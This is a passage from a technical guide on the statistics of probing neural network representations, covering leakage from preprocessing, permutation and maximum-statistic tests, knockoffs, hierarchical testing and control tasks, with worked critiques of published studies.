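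In one of their examples, inputs belong to equally common categories, each with its own average label. A researcher merges every category that appears only once in the dataset into a "rare" group and predicts zero for that group. A held-out input counts towards the size of its own category, so it needs only one training input from the same category to avoid the rare group, while a new input needs two. With 20 categories, 20 training inputs, one held-out input and no noise, their formulas give a mean squared error of 0.36 for the held-out input and 0.72 for a new one.

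The bias can also make held-out error too high. In another simulation, Moscovich and Rosset kept the eight features with the highest variance out of 100 or 1,000, then fitted a linear regression. A feature was sometimes kept because a held-out input had an extreme value on it, and extreme values tend to produce large errors. The held-out error was higher than the error on new data in every setting they show. In some small samples, a researcher would have discarded a useful model because its held-out error was higher than that of always predicting zero, even though the model did better than that on new data.

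For PCA, the evidence points towards optimism. Hornung, Bernau and colleagues (2015), in *A measure of the impact of CV incompleteness on prediction error estimation*, compared two error estimates on collections of mostly gene-expression data, one with the preparation step fitted to the whole dataset and one with it refitted in each training fold. They measured the bias as

$$1 - \frac{e_{\text{whole dataset}}}{e_{\text{training folds}}}$$

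and called values from 0.1 to 0.2 medium and from 0.2 to 0.4 strong. Fitting PCA to the whole dataset gave medium to strong bias in multiple settings. If the error with refitting is 30%, a strong bias would make it look like 18% to 24%. Normalizing the measurements beforehand made no noteworthy difference. The measure counts any pessimistic bias as zero, so it could not have detected the effect in Moscovich and Rosset's regression example.

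When there are more dimensions than inputs, PCA's directions partly follow the peculiarities of the inputs it was fitted to. If those include the held-out inputs, the components describe them better than they would describe new inputs, which can make the held-out results too optimistic.

### Fitting inside each training fold

The safer default is to treat the reduction as part of the probe. In each round of five-fold cross-validation, the researcher fits PCA to the 160 training inputs, fits the probe to their component scores, and uses the same mean and directions to compute scores for the other 40 inputs. The held-out inputs, like new ones, therefore have no influence on either fit.

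This takes little extra computation if the folds stay the same under every shuffle. Five PCA fits are enough for all 999 shuffles and all 100 labels, because the training representations in each fold never change. If the researcher rebuilds stratified folds after each shuffle, they have to refit PCA because the training inputs change.

Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad fitted PCA for their probes inside the folds, but chose which site in the network to probe using all the subjects, including those they later held out. Their macro-F1 scores may therefore be somewhat higher than they would be for new subjects, although the p-values are still valid.

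### Ten features selected from pure noise

A label-using reduction fitted only once can make pure noise look highly significant. Suppose the 768 features are random numbers, the label is also random, and the researcher keeps the ten features that correlate most strongly with the label across all 200 inputs. Chance alone gives these ten correlations of about 0.2 in size. A regression on all ten has an in-sample $R^2$ of about 0.30. (The ten squared correlations add up to about 0.39, but features selected for the same label also correlate with one another, so their contributions overlap.)

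The researcher then shuffles the label 999 times and refits the regression on the same ten features each time. Those features were not selected for the shuffled labels, so $R^2$ averages 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.02. No shuffle gives an $R^2$ near 0.30, so the p-value is 0.001.

Correcting for multiple comparisons does not help. If the researcher did this for 100 random labels, nearly all of them would get a p-value of 0.001 and would remain significant after BH correction.

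Selecting ten new features after every shuffle fixes this. The shuffled $R^2$ then also averages about 0.30, and the observed value is as likely to fall in the lower half of the null distribution as in the upper half.

Partial least squares gives a more extreme result on the same noise. Its first component explains about 79% of the label's variance in-sample, while that same component explains an average of 0.5% of a shuffled label's variance. A single component can overfit this much because the researcher has used the label to choose its 768 weights.

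Cross-validating only the final probe removes only some of the inflation. With ten features selected on all 200 inputs, the cross-validated $R^2$ on pure noise would still be about 0.2. *Common pitfalls*, part of the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, demonstrates the problem with 200 inputs, 10,000 random features and a random yes-or-no label. A classifier was 76% accurate on the test inputs when 25 features were selected on all the data, but 50% accurate when they were selected on the training inputs only. The manual recommends a *pipeline*, an object that joins the selection and the classifier so that the software refits both on each training set.

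If the researcher selects the reduction on all 200 inputs and repeats this after every shuffle, the p-value is valid but the score is still inflated. Selecting inside each fold removes that inflation, and rerunning the whole pipeline after every shuffle, including this selection, keeps the p-value valid.

### The same error in a study of depression

In 2017, Drysdale and colleagues proposed four biological subtypes of depression, based on brain scans and symptoms. They first selected fewer than 200 of about 35,000 measures of connectivity between brain regions, choosing those that correlated best with the symptoms. They then related these measures to the symptoms by canonical correlation analysis, and calculated significance with a formula that did not account for the selection.

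In *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* (2019), Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues repeated the analysis on 187 patients with depression, anxiety or both. They selected 150 of 37,675 connectivity measures by their correlation with any of 17 symptoms. The two strongest canonical correlations were 0.99 and 0.97, as high as those in the original study. The usual formula gave a p-value below 0.0001 for the relationship as a whole. When they shuffled the symptoms 1,999 times and repeated the selection each time, the same statistic had a p-value of 0.99. In ten-fold cross-validation with the selection redone within each fold, the two correlations averaged 0.07 and −0.07.

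Selection may not explain the entire gap between the two p-values, because the formula is approximate and becomes unreliable with 167 variables and only 187 people. The result also doesn't prove the original finding false. Dinga and colleagues studied a different group of patients, many with mild symptoms or in remission, and Drysdale and colleagues had some indirect support from 92 patients kept out of their main analysis.

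### Trying several reductions and reporting the best

A researcher who tries 10, 20, 50 and 100 principal components and reports the best score has used the label to choose the reduction. The chance that a label with no association is significant in at least one of the four settings can range from 5% to 20%, depending on how similar the settings' results are. In the running example, that means 5 to 20 expected false positives among 100 null labels.

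Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, measured how far such a search can lower the apparent error. They shuffled the diagnoses in gene-expression data from studies of colon and prostate cancer, then ran 124 variants of standard classifiers on the data. They selected the genes for each variant using only the training folds, so any remaining bias came from picking the best variant.

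| Error rate | Colon, 62 samples | Prostate, 102 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the more common class | 35% | 49% |
| Median over all variants and shuffles | 43% | 52% |
| Median of the best variant in each shuffle | 31% | 41% |

Much of the bias came from choosing among types of classifier, but choosing the reduction contributed too. For a nearest-neighbor classifier on the prostate data, the lowest error fell from 50% to 43% when the search also covered three ways of ranking genes and five options for how many genes to keep.

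Boulesteix and Strobl suggest reporting the best error next to the median best error on shuffled labels. For the colon data, the best error was 11% on the real diagnoses, and the median best error was 31% on shuffled ones. This is a fairer comparison than 11% against 50%, but it does not give a p-value.

### Taking the maximum over all settings

To get a p-value, the researcher can use the maximum-statistic test, taking the best score over all the settings after each shuffle.

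Hou, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *Widespread aberrant functional connectivity throughout the whole brain in obstructive sleep apnea*, used brain scans to distinguish 21 patients with the condition from 21 healthy people. They ranked about 4,000 connections between brain regions by how much they differed between the groups in the training data, and trained a linear classifier on the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. They repeated all ten versions for each of 10,000 shuffles of the group labels, and compared each real accuracy with the highest of the ten accuracies from each shuffle.

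| Connections kept | Correct, out of 42 | Accuracy | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 | 83.33% | 0.0001 |
| 30%, 80% and 100% | 30 | 71.43% | 0.0076 |
| The other six percentages | 29 | 69.05% | 0.067 |

By the coin-tossing formula, 29 correct out of 42 (69%) would have a p-value of about 0.01, so a 69% result would have been significant if treated as the only analysis. The correction properly accounts for the choice among ten percentages, but Hou and colleagues shuffled only the training labels within cross-validation, which tends to make the null distribution too narrow. With a wider null distribution, the 83% result would probably remain significant, though the 71% results might not. Even with a valid p-value, 83% is likely to overstate the accuracy on new patients because it is the best of ten results.

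The settings, like the labels in the original test, need scores on a common scale. In-sample $R^2$ would be a poor choice for comparing numbers of components, because the largest number would almost always score highest. Held-out scores reduce this problem but may still need standardizing.

With 100 labels, the researcher can do this for each label and apply BH to the results, as with the choice of layer. The researcher cannot validly choose the setting that makes the most labels significant and then report its ordinary p-values.

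The correction reduces power somewhat, but less than a bad choice of $k$ can. In the earlier power calculation, one label had its signal in the first 10 components and the other in component 40. A test with 10 components has 91% power for the first label and 5% for the second at the 0.05 level. Trying all four settings, with a Bonferroni correction for the four tests, gives at least 79% and 28%. The maximum-statistic test usually has slightly more power because the settings' scores are correlated.

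### Other ways to handle the choice

Fixing the setting beforehand needs no correction. Kong and Li set their ridge penalty to 100 before looking at performance on the main benchmark, and used it for all three language models. In a separate check, they chose among five penalties by cross-validation on the development data. In the permutation tests they ran on that version, they repeated the choice after every shuffle. A fixed rule, such as keeping 95% of the variance, works as well as a fixed number. However, a setting fixed beforehand may suit some labels badly.

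*Nested cross-validation* lets the researcher choose a setting without inflating the score. Within each set of 160 training inputs, an inner round of cross-validation picks the number of components, and the researcher tests the resulting probe on the other 40. The score describes the whole procedure, including the choice, so different folds may use different numbers of components. Boulesteix and Strobl accept this for tuning one classifier, but consider it too computationally demanding and hard to interpret for choosing among many types of classifier. They prefer untouched validation data where possible, which they think requires at least about 150 observations.

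The inner cross-validation loop uses the labels to choose a setting, so a permutation test has to repeat that choice for every shuffle. With four settings and five folds in both the inner and outer loops, one label requires 105 fits per shuffle, or about 105,000 for 999 shuffles. Using the maximum score over settings as the test statistic instead requires about 20,000.

The researcher can also report the results for every setting. *Linked dimensions of psychopathology and connectivity in functional brain networks* does this for another canonical correlation analysis of brain connectivity and psychiatric symptoms. Its results held up when the researchers varied the number of connectivity features and when they replaced a penalty on the weights with PCA. Such agreement suggests that the results don't depend much on the choice of method, but it is not independent replication because all the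 versions use the same people.

| Approach | P-value | Held-out score | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix one setting | Valid without correction | Not biased by the choice | May miss labels that need another setting |
| Maximum over settings | Valid | Best score is optimistic | Some loss of power |
| Nested cross-validation | Valid if repeated after every shuffle | Not biased by the choice | Many more fits |
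| Report every setting | Each valid on its own | Each unbiased by selection | Gives no single answer |

Boulesteix and Strobl object that a full list of results leaves readers wondering which one is right. That is a fair complaint about 124 classifiers but less so about four numbers of components. A researcher who wants one answer can call a label significant only if it is significant at every setting. This needs no correction for the number of settings, because a false positive would have to pass every test. However, power is at most that of the least powerful setting, so if one setting keeps only 10 components, the label encoded in component 40 would almost never pass.

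### The random seed of UMAP

UMAP uses random numbers to arrange the inputs, so two runs on the same representations can give different maps. The *seed* is the number that starts the random-number generator. Engelmann and Bernabeu fixed the seed when they compared three networks for images of the eye in *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data* (2024). They also turned off parallel processing, since it can make results differ even with the same seed. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis with another distance measure and when they first reduced the representations to 100 principal components.

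The simplest approach is to fix the seed before seeing any scores, run UMAP once, and use the saved map for every shuffle. Fitting UMAP inside the training folds produces five maps to save instead of one. Drawing a new random seed for every analysis, including the one on the real labels, is also valid but takes much longer and adds noise.

A researcher who tries 20 UMAP seeds and keeps the map that best separates patients from controls is using the labels, even if they choose by eye from a colored plot. One remedy is to score all 20 maps after each shuffle and record the best score. Another is to average the score over the 20 maps, for both the real and the shuffled labels, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky map. UMAP doesn't use the labels, so either remedy requires computing the 20 maps only once.

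## Testing individual features instead of the whole representation

A significant probe result shows that a representation predicts a label, but not which of its 768 features the prediction depends on. To identify those features, a researcher has to test them one at a time or in groups. This takes many more tests, and the researcher must also choose between two meanings of "associated".

### Three null hypotheses

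Here $h$ is the representation, $h_j$ is one feature, $h_{-j}$ is the other 767 features, and $y$ is the label. The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "given".

| Null hypothesis | In symbols | Meaning of a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Whole representation | $y \perp h$ | The features together contain information about the label |
| Marginal | $y \perp h_j$ | Feature $j$ contains information about the label on its own |
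| Conditional | $y \perp h_j \mid h_{-j}$ | Feature $j$ contains information that the other features lack |

Suppose a memory score correlates at 0.5 with feature A. Feature B is a noisy copy of A that correlates with A at 0.8 and has no other connection to memory. B's correlation with the score is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so with 200 people both features are almost certain to be significant in marginal tests. In a conditional test, only A has a real association, because B adds no information about the score once A is known.

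The more closely B resembles A, the harder it is to detect A's own contribution. The table shows this for a conditional test at the 0.05 level with 200 people.

| Correlation between A and B | B's correlation with the score | A's partial correlation with the score, given B | Power to detect A, given B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.33 | over 99% |
| 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.18 | 71% |
| 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.08 | 21% |

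If B were an exact copy of A, both features would be null under the conditional hypothesis, even though each predicts the score well. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with three features, in which the third is the difference between the first two. Any two determine the remaining one, so none adds anything to the other two and all three are null.

A feature can also matter only in combination with others. In another example from Candès and colleagues, two features are coin tosses and the label records whether exactly one of them came up heads. Neither toss is associated with the label on its own, but together they determine it. A linear probe would miss this pattern too, but it would detect a case where feature A is the label plus scanner noise and feature B is the scanner noise alone. B is uncorrelated with the label, but subtracting B from A recovers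 the label.

The choice of hypothesis determines what counts as an error. Feature B in the table is a correct discovery in a marginal test but a false positive in a conditional one, so two papers that both control the FDR at 5% may be limiting different kinds of error. Marginal tests suit a researcher who wants any unit that can detect a diagnosis, while conditional tests suit one who wants a list without duplicates.

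Conditional tests are also harder to run. With 200 people, the other 767 features can fit any label exactly, so ordinary regression cannot show whether one more feature helps. The researcher needs more inputs, fewer features, or outside knowledge of how the features relate to each other.

### The grid of features and labels

Testing each of 768 features against each of 100 labels takes 76,800 tests, and testing the 32,768 units of a sparse autoencoder takes 3,276,800. The table shows what this requires for marginal tests of correlation with 200 inputs. The power column is for a feature whose true correlation with the label is 0.3, and the last two columns apply if the p-values come from separate permutation tests.

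| Grid | Bonferroni threshold | Correlation needed | Power | Shuffles needed for a single discovery | Shortest possible BH list with 999 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 feature, 1 label | 0.05 | 0.14 | 99% | 19 | 1 |
| 768 features, 1 label | 0.000065 | 0.28 | 63% | 15,359 | 16 |
| 768 features, 100 labels | 0.00000065 | 0.34 | 25% | 1,535,999 | 1,536 |
| 32,768 units, 100 labels | 0.000000015 | 0.39 | 8% | 65,535,999 | 65,536 |

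With the maximum-statistic test, 999 joint shuffles are enough for the whole grid, which keeps the computation manageable. Each shuffle takes about 15 million multiplications to compute all 76,800 correlations. In a grid, however, the test controls the FWER only approximately when some associations are real. Shuffling a label breaks both its real association with one feature and its chance association with another, which can change how the scores of the null pairs vary together.

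Sparse units may also be active in too few people to reach significance. Suppose 100 of the 200 people have a diagnosis and a unit is active in only two people. Those two will have the same diagnostic status about half the time by chance, so the unit can never be significant if the test uses only whether it is active. To pass the threshold for the full autoencoder grid, a unit would have to be active in at least 25 people, even if all of them had the diagnosis or all of them lacked it. The researcher can drop rarer units before testing without biasing the p-values, because how often a unit is active does not depend on the labels.

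Despite the stricter threshold, single-feature tests sometimes have more power than a probe. If one feature explains 10% of a label's variance, a test of all 768 features with Bonferroni correction detects it 72% of the time. In the earlier power calculation, a regression on 100 components with an equally strong signal had only 26% power. If ten uncorrelated features each explain 1% instead, the single-feature tests have about a 5% chance of detecting any of them. A probe does much better in this case if a few components contain the signal.

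### Features depend on the choice of axes

A rotation multiplies the representation by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which turns the axes without changing any distances. For any probe weights $w$,

$$w^\top h = (Rw)^\top (Rh)$$

A linear probe on the rotated features can therefore make the same predictions with rotated weights. PCA with all components kept subtracts the mean and then rotates the features, so it does not change the predictions of an unregularized linear probe. (When there are more features than inputs, many sets of weights fit equally well, and this holds for the set with the smallest norm.) PCA does not change a ridge probe's predictions either, provided the researcher does not rescale the components, because rotation preserves the length of $w$.

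Rotating the representation can change single-feature results. Suppose the 768 features are uncorrelated with equal variance, and only one of them correlates with a diagnosis, at 0.5. A rotation that spreads this feature evenly over all the new axes gives each a correlation of $0.5/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.018. The list of significant features goes from one entry to none, although the representation contains the same information. A finding that no single feature encodes the diagnosis therefore depends on the chosen axes as well as the network.

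PCA also removes much of the difference between marginal and conditional tests. Its components are uncorrelated, so a component's coefficient in a linear regression is the same whichever others are included. The test results can still differ, because including other informative components reduces the unexplained variance and makes each remaining association easier to detect. Individual neurons and sparse-autoencoder units are usually correlated, so the choice between marginal and conditional tests matters more for them.

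### How knockoffs work

*Knockoffs* are synthetic copies of the features that serve as controls in conditional tests. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) introduced them for linear regression with more inputs than features. Candès and colleagues extended them to any number of features and any relationship between features and label, provided the researcher knows the distribution of the features.

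1. **Make a copy of every feature without using the labels.** Swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged. For normally distributed features with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the features and copies together need the covariance matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} \Sigma & \Sigma - \mathrm{diag}(s) \\ \Sigma - \mathrm{diag}(s) & \Sigma \end{pmatrix}$$

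The copy of A then correlates with B exactly as A does. The numbers in $s$ control how much each feature differs from its copy.

2. **Fit one model to the features and copies together, and compare their importance.** A common choice is a linear model with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. The importance difference for feature $j$ is

$$W_j = |\hat\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

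where $\hat\beta_j$ is the weight on the feature and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight on its copy.

3. **Choose a threshold.** If a feature is null, it is interchangeable with its copy, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with $W_j \le -t$ therefore estimates how many null features have $W_j \ge t$. Call the first of these counts $N_-(t)$, and let $N_+(t)$ be the number of all features with $W_j \ge t$. The *knockoff+* threshold for a target FDR of $q$ is the smallest positive $t$ that satisfies

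$$\frac{1 + N_-(t)}{N_+(t)} \le q$$

The researcher selects every feature whose $W_j$ is at least this large.

For example, if 40 features have a $W_j$ of at least 0.2 and three have a $W_j$ of −0.2 or less, the fraction is (1 + 3)/40 = 0.1, which just meets a target of 0.1. The fraction cannot be smaller than one divided by the number of selected features, so at $q = 0.1$ knockoff+ selects either no features or at least ten. *Knockoffs for the Mass* (Gimenez, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) used a target of 0.3 on real data for this reason, and selected 14 of 284 features for predicting cancer.

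Shuffled features cannot replace the synthetic copies (knockoffs). Shuffling the rows of the feature table preserves the correlations among the features but removes those between the shuffled and original features. A redundant feature such as B therefore scores higher than its shuffled copy, because B is correlated with A and the copy is not. Barber and Candès simulated 100 features, 30 of which affected the outcome, with pairwise correlations of 0.3. At a target FDR of 20%, the actual FDR was 45.6% with shuffled features and 12.3% with knockoffs.

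Candès and colleagues also describe a *conditional randomization test*, which gives a p-value for each feature. The researcher repeatedly redraws feature $j$ from its distribution given the other features, refits the model each time, and computes the p-value from the scores as $(1 + c)/(B + 1)$. For 768 features and one label, Bonferroni correction would require about 12 million refits, while knockoffs need one fit per label.

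With 100 labels, the same knockoff copies work for every label, but the FDR guarantee applies to each label's list separately. For a label with no associations, knockoff+ at $q = 0.1$ can produce a list of false discoveries up to 10% of the time. If all 100 labels were null, it could produce such lists for up to ten labels on average, each with at least ten features.

### Knockoffs applied to a sparse autoencoder

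In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar used knockoffs to look for units associated with sentiment in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The autoencoder had 32,768 units for one layer, and the labels marked 4,096 film-review sentences as positive or negative. Estimating the covariance matrix required more sentences than units, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 units with the highest average activation, a choice that did not involve the labels.

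With normally distributed copies, a penalized logistic regression and a target FDR of 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 units passed. The formula implies that at most 11 units had a $W$ of −0.158 or less, since $(1 + 11)/129$ is 0.093 and one more unit would raise the ratio above 0.1.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the units encode sentiment and the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the 75% does not follow, because Knockoff+ limits the share of false discoveries among the 129 selected units, but not the share of real associations among the 383 it leaves out. It also tests each unit conditional on the others, so two units that respond to nearly the same praise words may both go unselected, like A and B at a correlation of 0.99, even if each predicts sentiment well on its own.

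The study appears to have missed some units. Of the 512 values of $W$, 332 are positive and 180 are zero or negative. If null units are positive as often as negative, they account for at most about 180 of the positive values. That leaves about 152 units (30%) with a real association, with a standard error of about 19 units. This estimate is low because units with weak associations often have a negative $W$.

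The way Enkhbayar built the copies may also have reduced power. The study used the same value of $s$ for every unit, based on the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. Candès and colleagues warn that with many features this eigenvalue tends to be extremely small, which makes the copies nearly indistinguishable from the originals. Gimenez and colleagues point out that even exact copies of the features are valid knockoffs, but every $W$ is then zero and the method selects no features.

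The method relies on about half of all null units having a negative $W$, so strongly negative values are expected even if nothing is wrong with the units. Enkhbayar nevertheless calls units with such values misleading, because their copies were more useful than the units themselves.

The selected units have an average $W$ 5.4 times the average absolute value among the rest, and the standardized difference between the two groups (Cohen's *d*) is 1.79. Neither figure is independent support, because the groups were defined by $W$, which makes a gap inevitable. Taking the top quarter of pure normal noise would give a ratio of about 2 and a standardized difference of about 2.7, larger than the study's.

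### The normal model of sparse activations

The guarantee for the 129 selected units depends on the copies being valid. The method assumes nothing about how the features relate to the label, but it draws the copies from a normal distribution, even though Enkhbayar lists the lack of any normality assumption among its strengths. Sparse-autoencoder units are far from normal. One selected unit is active on 5% of the sentences and zero on the rest, whereas a normally distributed copy is almost never exactly zero.

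Using the wrong model of the features is sometimes harmless, but it can also greatly inflate the false discovery rate (FDR). Gimenez and colleagues simulated 30 features from a mixture of three normal distributions and set a target FDR of 20%. The actual FDR was 56% when they built the copies from a single normal distribution and 18% when they used a mixture model. The features were nearly uncorrelated under the single distribution, so the copies of redundant features were poor controls.

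Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs*, had better results with normally distributed copies of categorical HIV mutation data. With 200 observations and a target of 20%, the FDR was near or below the target in almost all cases, though power ranged from 10% to 64%. They also prove that normal copies control the FDR in large samples if $W$ depends only on means and covariances, as it does for differences in correlation or linear regression coefficients. The proof does not cover the autoencoder study because logistic regression weights depend on more than means and covariances.

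*Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) shows that FDR control depends on how closely the assumed distribution of each feature, given the others, matches the true one. This distribution is easier to learn for language models than for brain scans, because a researcher can run the model on millions of unlabeled sentences. The researcher can also check FDR control directly by generating artificial labels from a few known units, running the whole procedure on many random subsets of sentences, and counting how often it selects units that were not used to generate the labels.

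### Comparing neurons with one another

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) tested whether single neurons in TabPFN, a network for tabular data, respond to single concepts, in this case diagnosis codes. The tests used four prediction tasks from an emergency department. TabPFN has 12 layers of 192 neurons each, 2,304 in all.

For each concept, they ranked the neurons by mutual information, a measure of association that is not limited to linear relationships. If a share $\hat p_{ij}$ of neurons score at least as high as neuron $i$ for concept $j$, the neuron's *surprisal* is $-\log \hat p_{ij}$. Its *selectivity* is the share of its total surprisal, over all $C$ concepts, that comes from this one:

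$$s_{ij} = \frac{-\log \hat p_{ij}}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} -\log \hat p_{ic}}$$

The null hypothesis is that no neuron is preferentially associated with any concept. Unlike the three hypotheses above, it compares neurons with one another rather than with chance. No neuron would therefore stand out if all of them encoded a diagnosis equally well. Some neuron would also rank first for a diagnosis that none of them encoded.

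If a neuron's surprisals for different concepts are independent and identically distributed under the null hypothesis, the p-value for selectivity is $(1 - s_{ij})^{C-1}$. The p-value for surprisal is $\hat p_{ij}$. Knauer and Rodner take the smaller of the two and multiply it by $2NC$, a Bonferroni correction for two tests on each of $N$ neurons and $C$ concepts. This controls the FWER in large samples if the assumptions hold. But the surprisal test can never produce a significant result, because its smallest p-value, $1/N$, becomes $2C$ after correction, which is always above 1. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that selectivity effectively determines significance.

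They picked the neuron and concept with the best combination of surprisal and selectivity for each task.

| Task | Concept | Surprisal | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | Congenital malformations | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.0000021 |
| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.0057 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
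| Death or intensive care | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The last row has the highest surprisal possible with 2,304 neurons, which some neuron reaches for every concept even in random data.

The two significant results rely heavily on the independence assumption. A selectivity of 0.73 with a surprisal of 6.13 means the neuron's surprisals for all the other concepts add up to only about 2.3, whereas under the null hypothesis each would average 1. Ranking unusually low for nearly every other concept could be true selectivity, but a neuron that barely responds to any input would also rank low for most concepts at once, and a single chance association would then make it look selective. Shuffling the concept labels jointly and repeating the whole search would account for this dependence.

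### Testing groups before single features

*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) describes CUTTIE, a method that addresses redundancy by testing groups of units first. The researcher uses one part of the data to arrange a layer's units in a tree, with strongly correlated units close together. The top of the tree is the whole layer, and the ends are single units. The researcher then tests the whole layer on separate data, and tests the two groups below any group only if that group is significant.

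The null hypothesis for a cluster $G$ is conditional:

$$y \perp h_G \mid h_{-G}$$

meaning that the units in the cluster add nothing to the rest of the layer. For the whole layer there is no rest, so this is the whole-representation hypothesis. For a single unit it is the conditional hypothesis for one feature.

In a layer of $M$ units, a cluster of $|G|$ units is significant if its p-value is at most $\alpha |G|/M$. With 768 units and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is 0.05 for the whole layer, 0.00625 for a cluster of 96, 0.00013 for a pair, and 0.000065 for a single unit, which is the ordinary Bonferroni threshold.

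These thresholds control the FWER. The null clusters with no larger null cluster above them do not overlap, so their thresholds add up to at most $\alpha$. Because testing runs from the top down, any false rejection requires rejecting at least one of these clusters. The chance of any false rejection is therefore also at most $\alpha$.

This requires a valid p-value at every step. CUTTIE regresses the label and the units in the cluster on the remaining units, then tests whether the residuals are correlated. The p-values are valid in large samples if the regressions are accurate enough. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Shah and Peters proved that for continuous data, a conditional independence test that controls false positives in every possible case has no power.

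In simulations with 32 units, CUTTIE kept the FWER close to 5%. When the label-related units were correlated with units that added no information about the label, marginal tests nearly always selected at least one of the redundant units, which counts as an error under the conditional hypothesis. In another simulation, informative units came in pairs with a correlation of 0.9. Conditional tests of single units were reliable only with 2,000 or more inputs, but CUTTIE located almost every pair with 200. It could not identify which unit of a pair mattered, and its power for single units is never higher than that of ordinary conditional tests with Bonferroni correction.

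*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* also applies the method to a network that predicts how accessible a DNA sequence is in 12 types of zebrafish cell. The tests used each unit's contribution to the network's predictions instead of its activation. Of 352 units in five layers, 112 were significant, with the FWER over all layers limited to 2.5%. Several responded to DNA patterns that biologists already associate with the relevant cell types. The paper states that a non-significant result does not show that a cluster is null, so the other 240 units may include some that matter.

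The error guarantee depends on the 18,000 DNA segments in the test data being independent. They all come from two chromosomes, so neighboring segments may resemble each other, which would make some p-values too small. The researchers chose the segments with the most cell-type-specific accessibility, so the results apply only to segments of that kind.

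## What significant and non-significant results show

Suppose one diagnosis is still significant after the researcher has shuffled the right units, repeated every step that uses the labels, and corrected for all 100 labels. This is evidence that the diagnosis and the representation are statistically dependent, meaning that a person's chance of having the diagnosis varies with their representation. It is not evidence that training created this information, that the network uses it, or that the association is strong.

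Even a perfect score may not show what causes an association. Zare trained probes to tell whether a brain recording came from a Western dataset or a Korean hospital. The AUC was 1.000 for all five networks, compared with averages of 0.488 to 0.506 on shuffled labels. The association is beyond doubt, but the two datasets differ in equipment, preprocessing and patients, and the score does not show which of these differences produced it.

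Researchers can test more specific claims by replacing the shuffled labels with another comparison.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a higher real score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The network and the inputs | The representation and the label are associated |
| Control task | The network, the inputs, and which inputs share a label | The probe does more than memorize a label for each group of inputs |
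| Randomly initialized networks | The architecture, the inputs and the real labels | Training made the label easier to predict |
| Probe on the raw input | The inputs and the real labels | The label is easier to predict from the representation than from the input |

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studies probes that assign each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. In its *control task*, every distinct word gets one random tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs. A probe can do well on new sentences in this task only by recognizing each word and remembering its tag. The best possible accuracy is therefore the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the control task.

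An ordinary shuffle would not detect this kind of memorization. It gives each occurrence of a word its own random tag, so memorizing words doesn't help, and any probe falls to chance on new sentences. The control task gives every occurrence of a word the same tag, much as shuffling diagnoses by participant gives all of a participant's recordings the same diagnosis.

Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

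| Probe | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large nonlinear one can learn nearly any tag for any word. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Making the probes smaller increased selectivity and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not help the nonlinear probes on this task.

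Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorized the real tags, not that it did. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also criticizes the design of the control task. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorize each word's tag and guess the most common tag for unfamiliar words, so the two tasks differ in more than whether their labels are random.

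*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a selectivity result that contradicted its other experiments. A prompting-based probe reached 74.48% accuracy on a control task for parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison. The researchers question the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. A representation that identifies each word makes the control task easier, so control accuracy also depends on the representation.

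Control tasks can also be adapted to other kinds of structure. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching, or transplanting, a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher on the real labels than on this second control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they must have used something besides position.

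### Randomly initialized networks

To test whether training made a label easier to predict, the researcher resets the network's weights to random values $B$ times and fits a new probe to the real labels each time. If $c$ of these probes score at least as high as the probe on the trained network, the p-value is again $(1 + c)/(B + 1)$.

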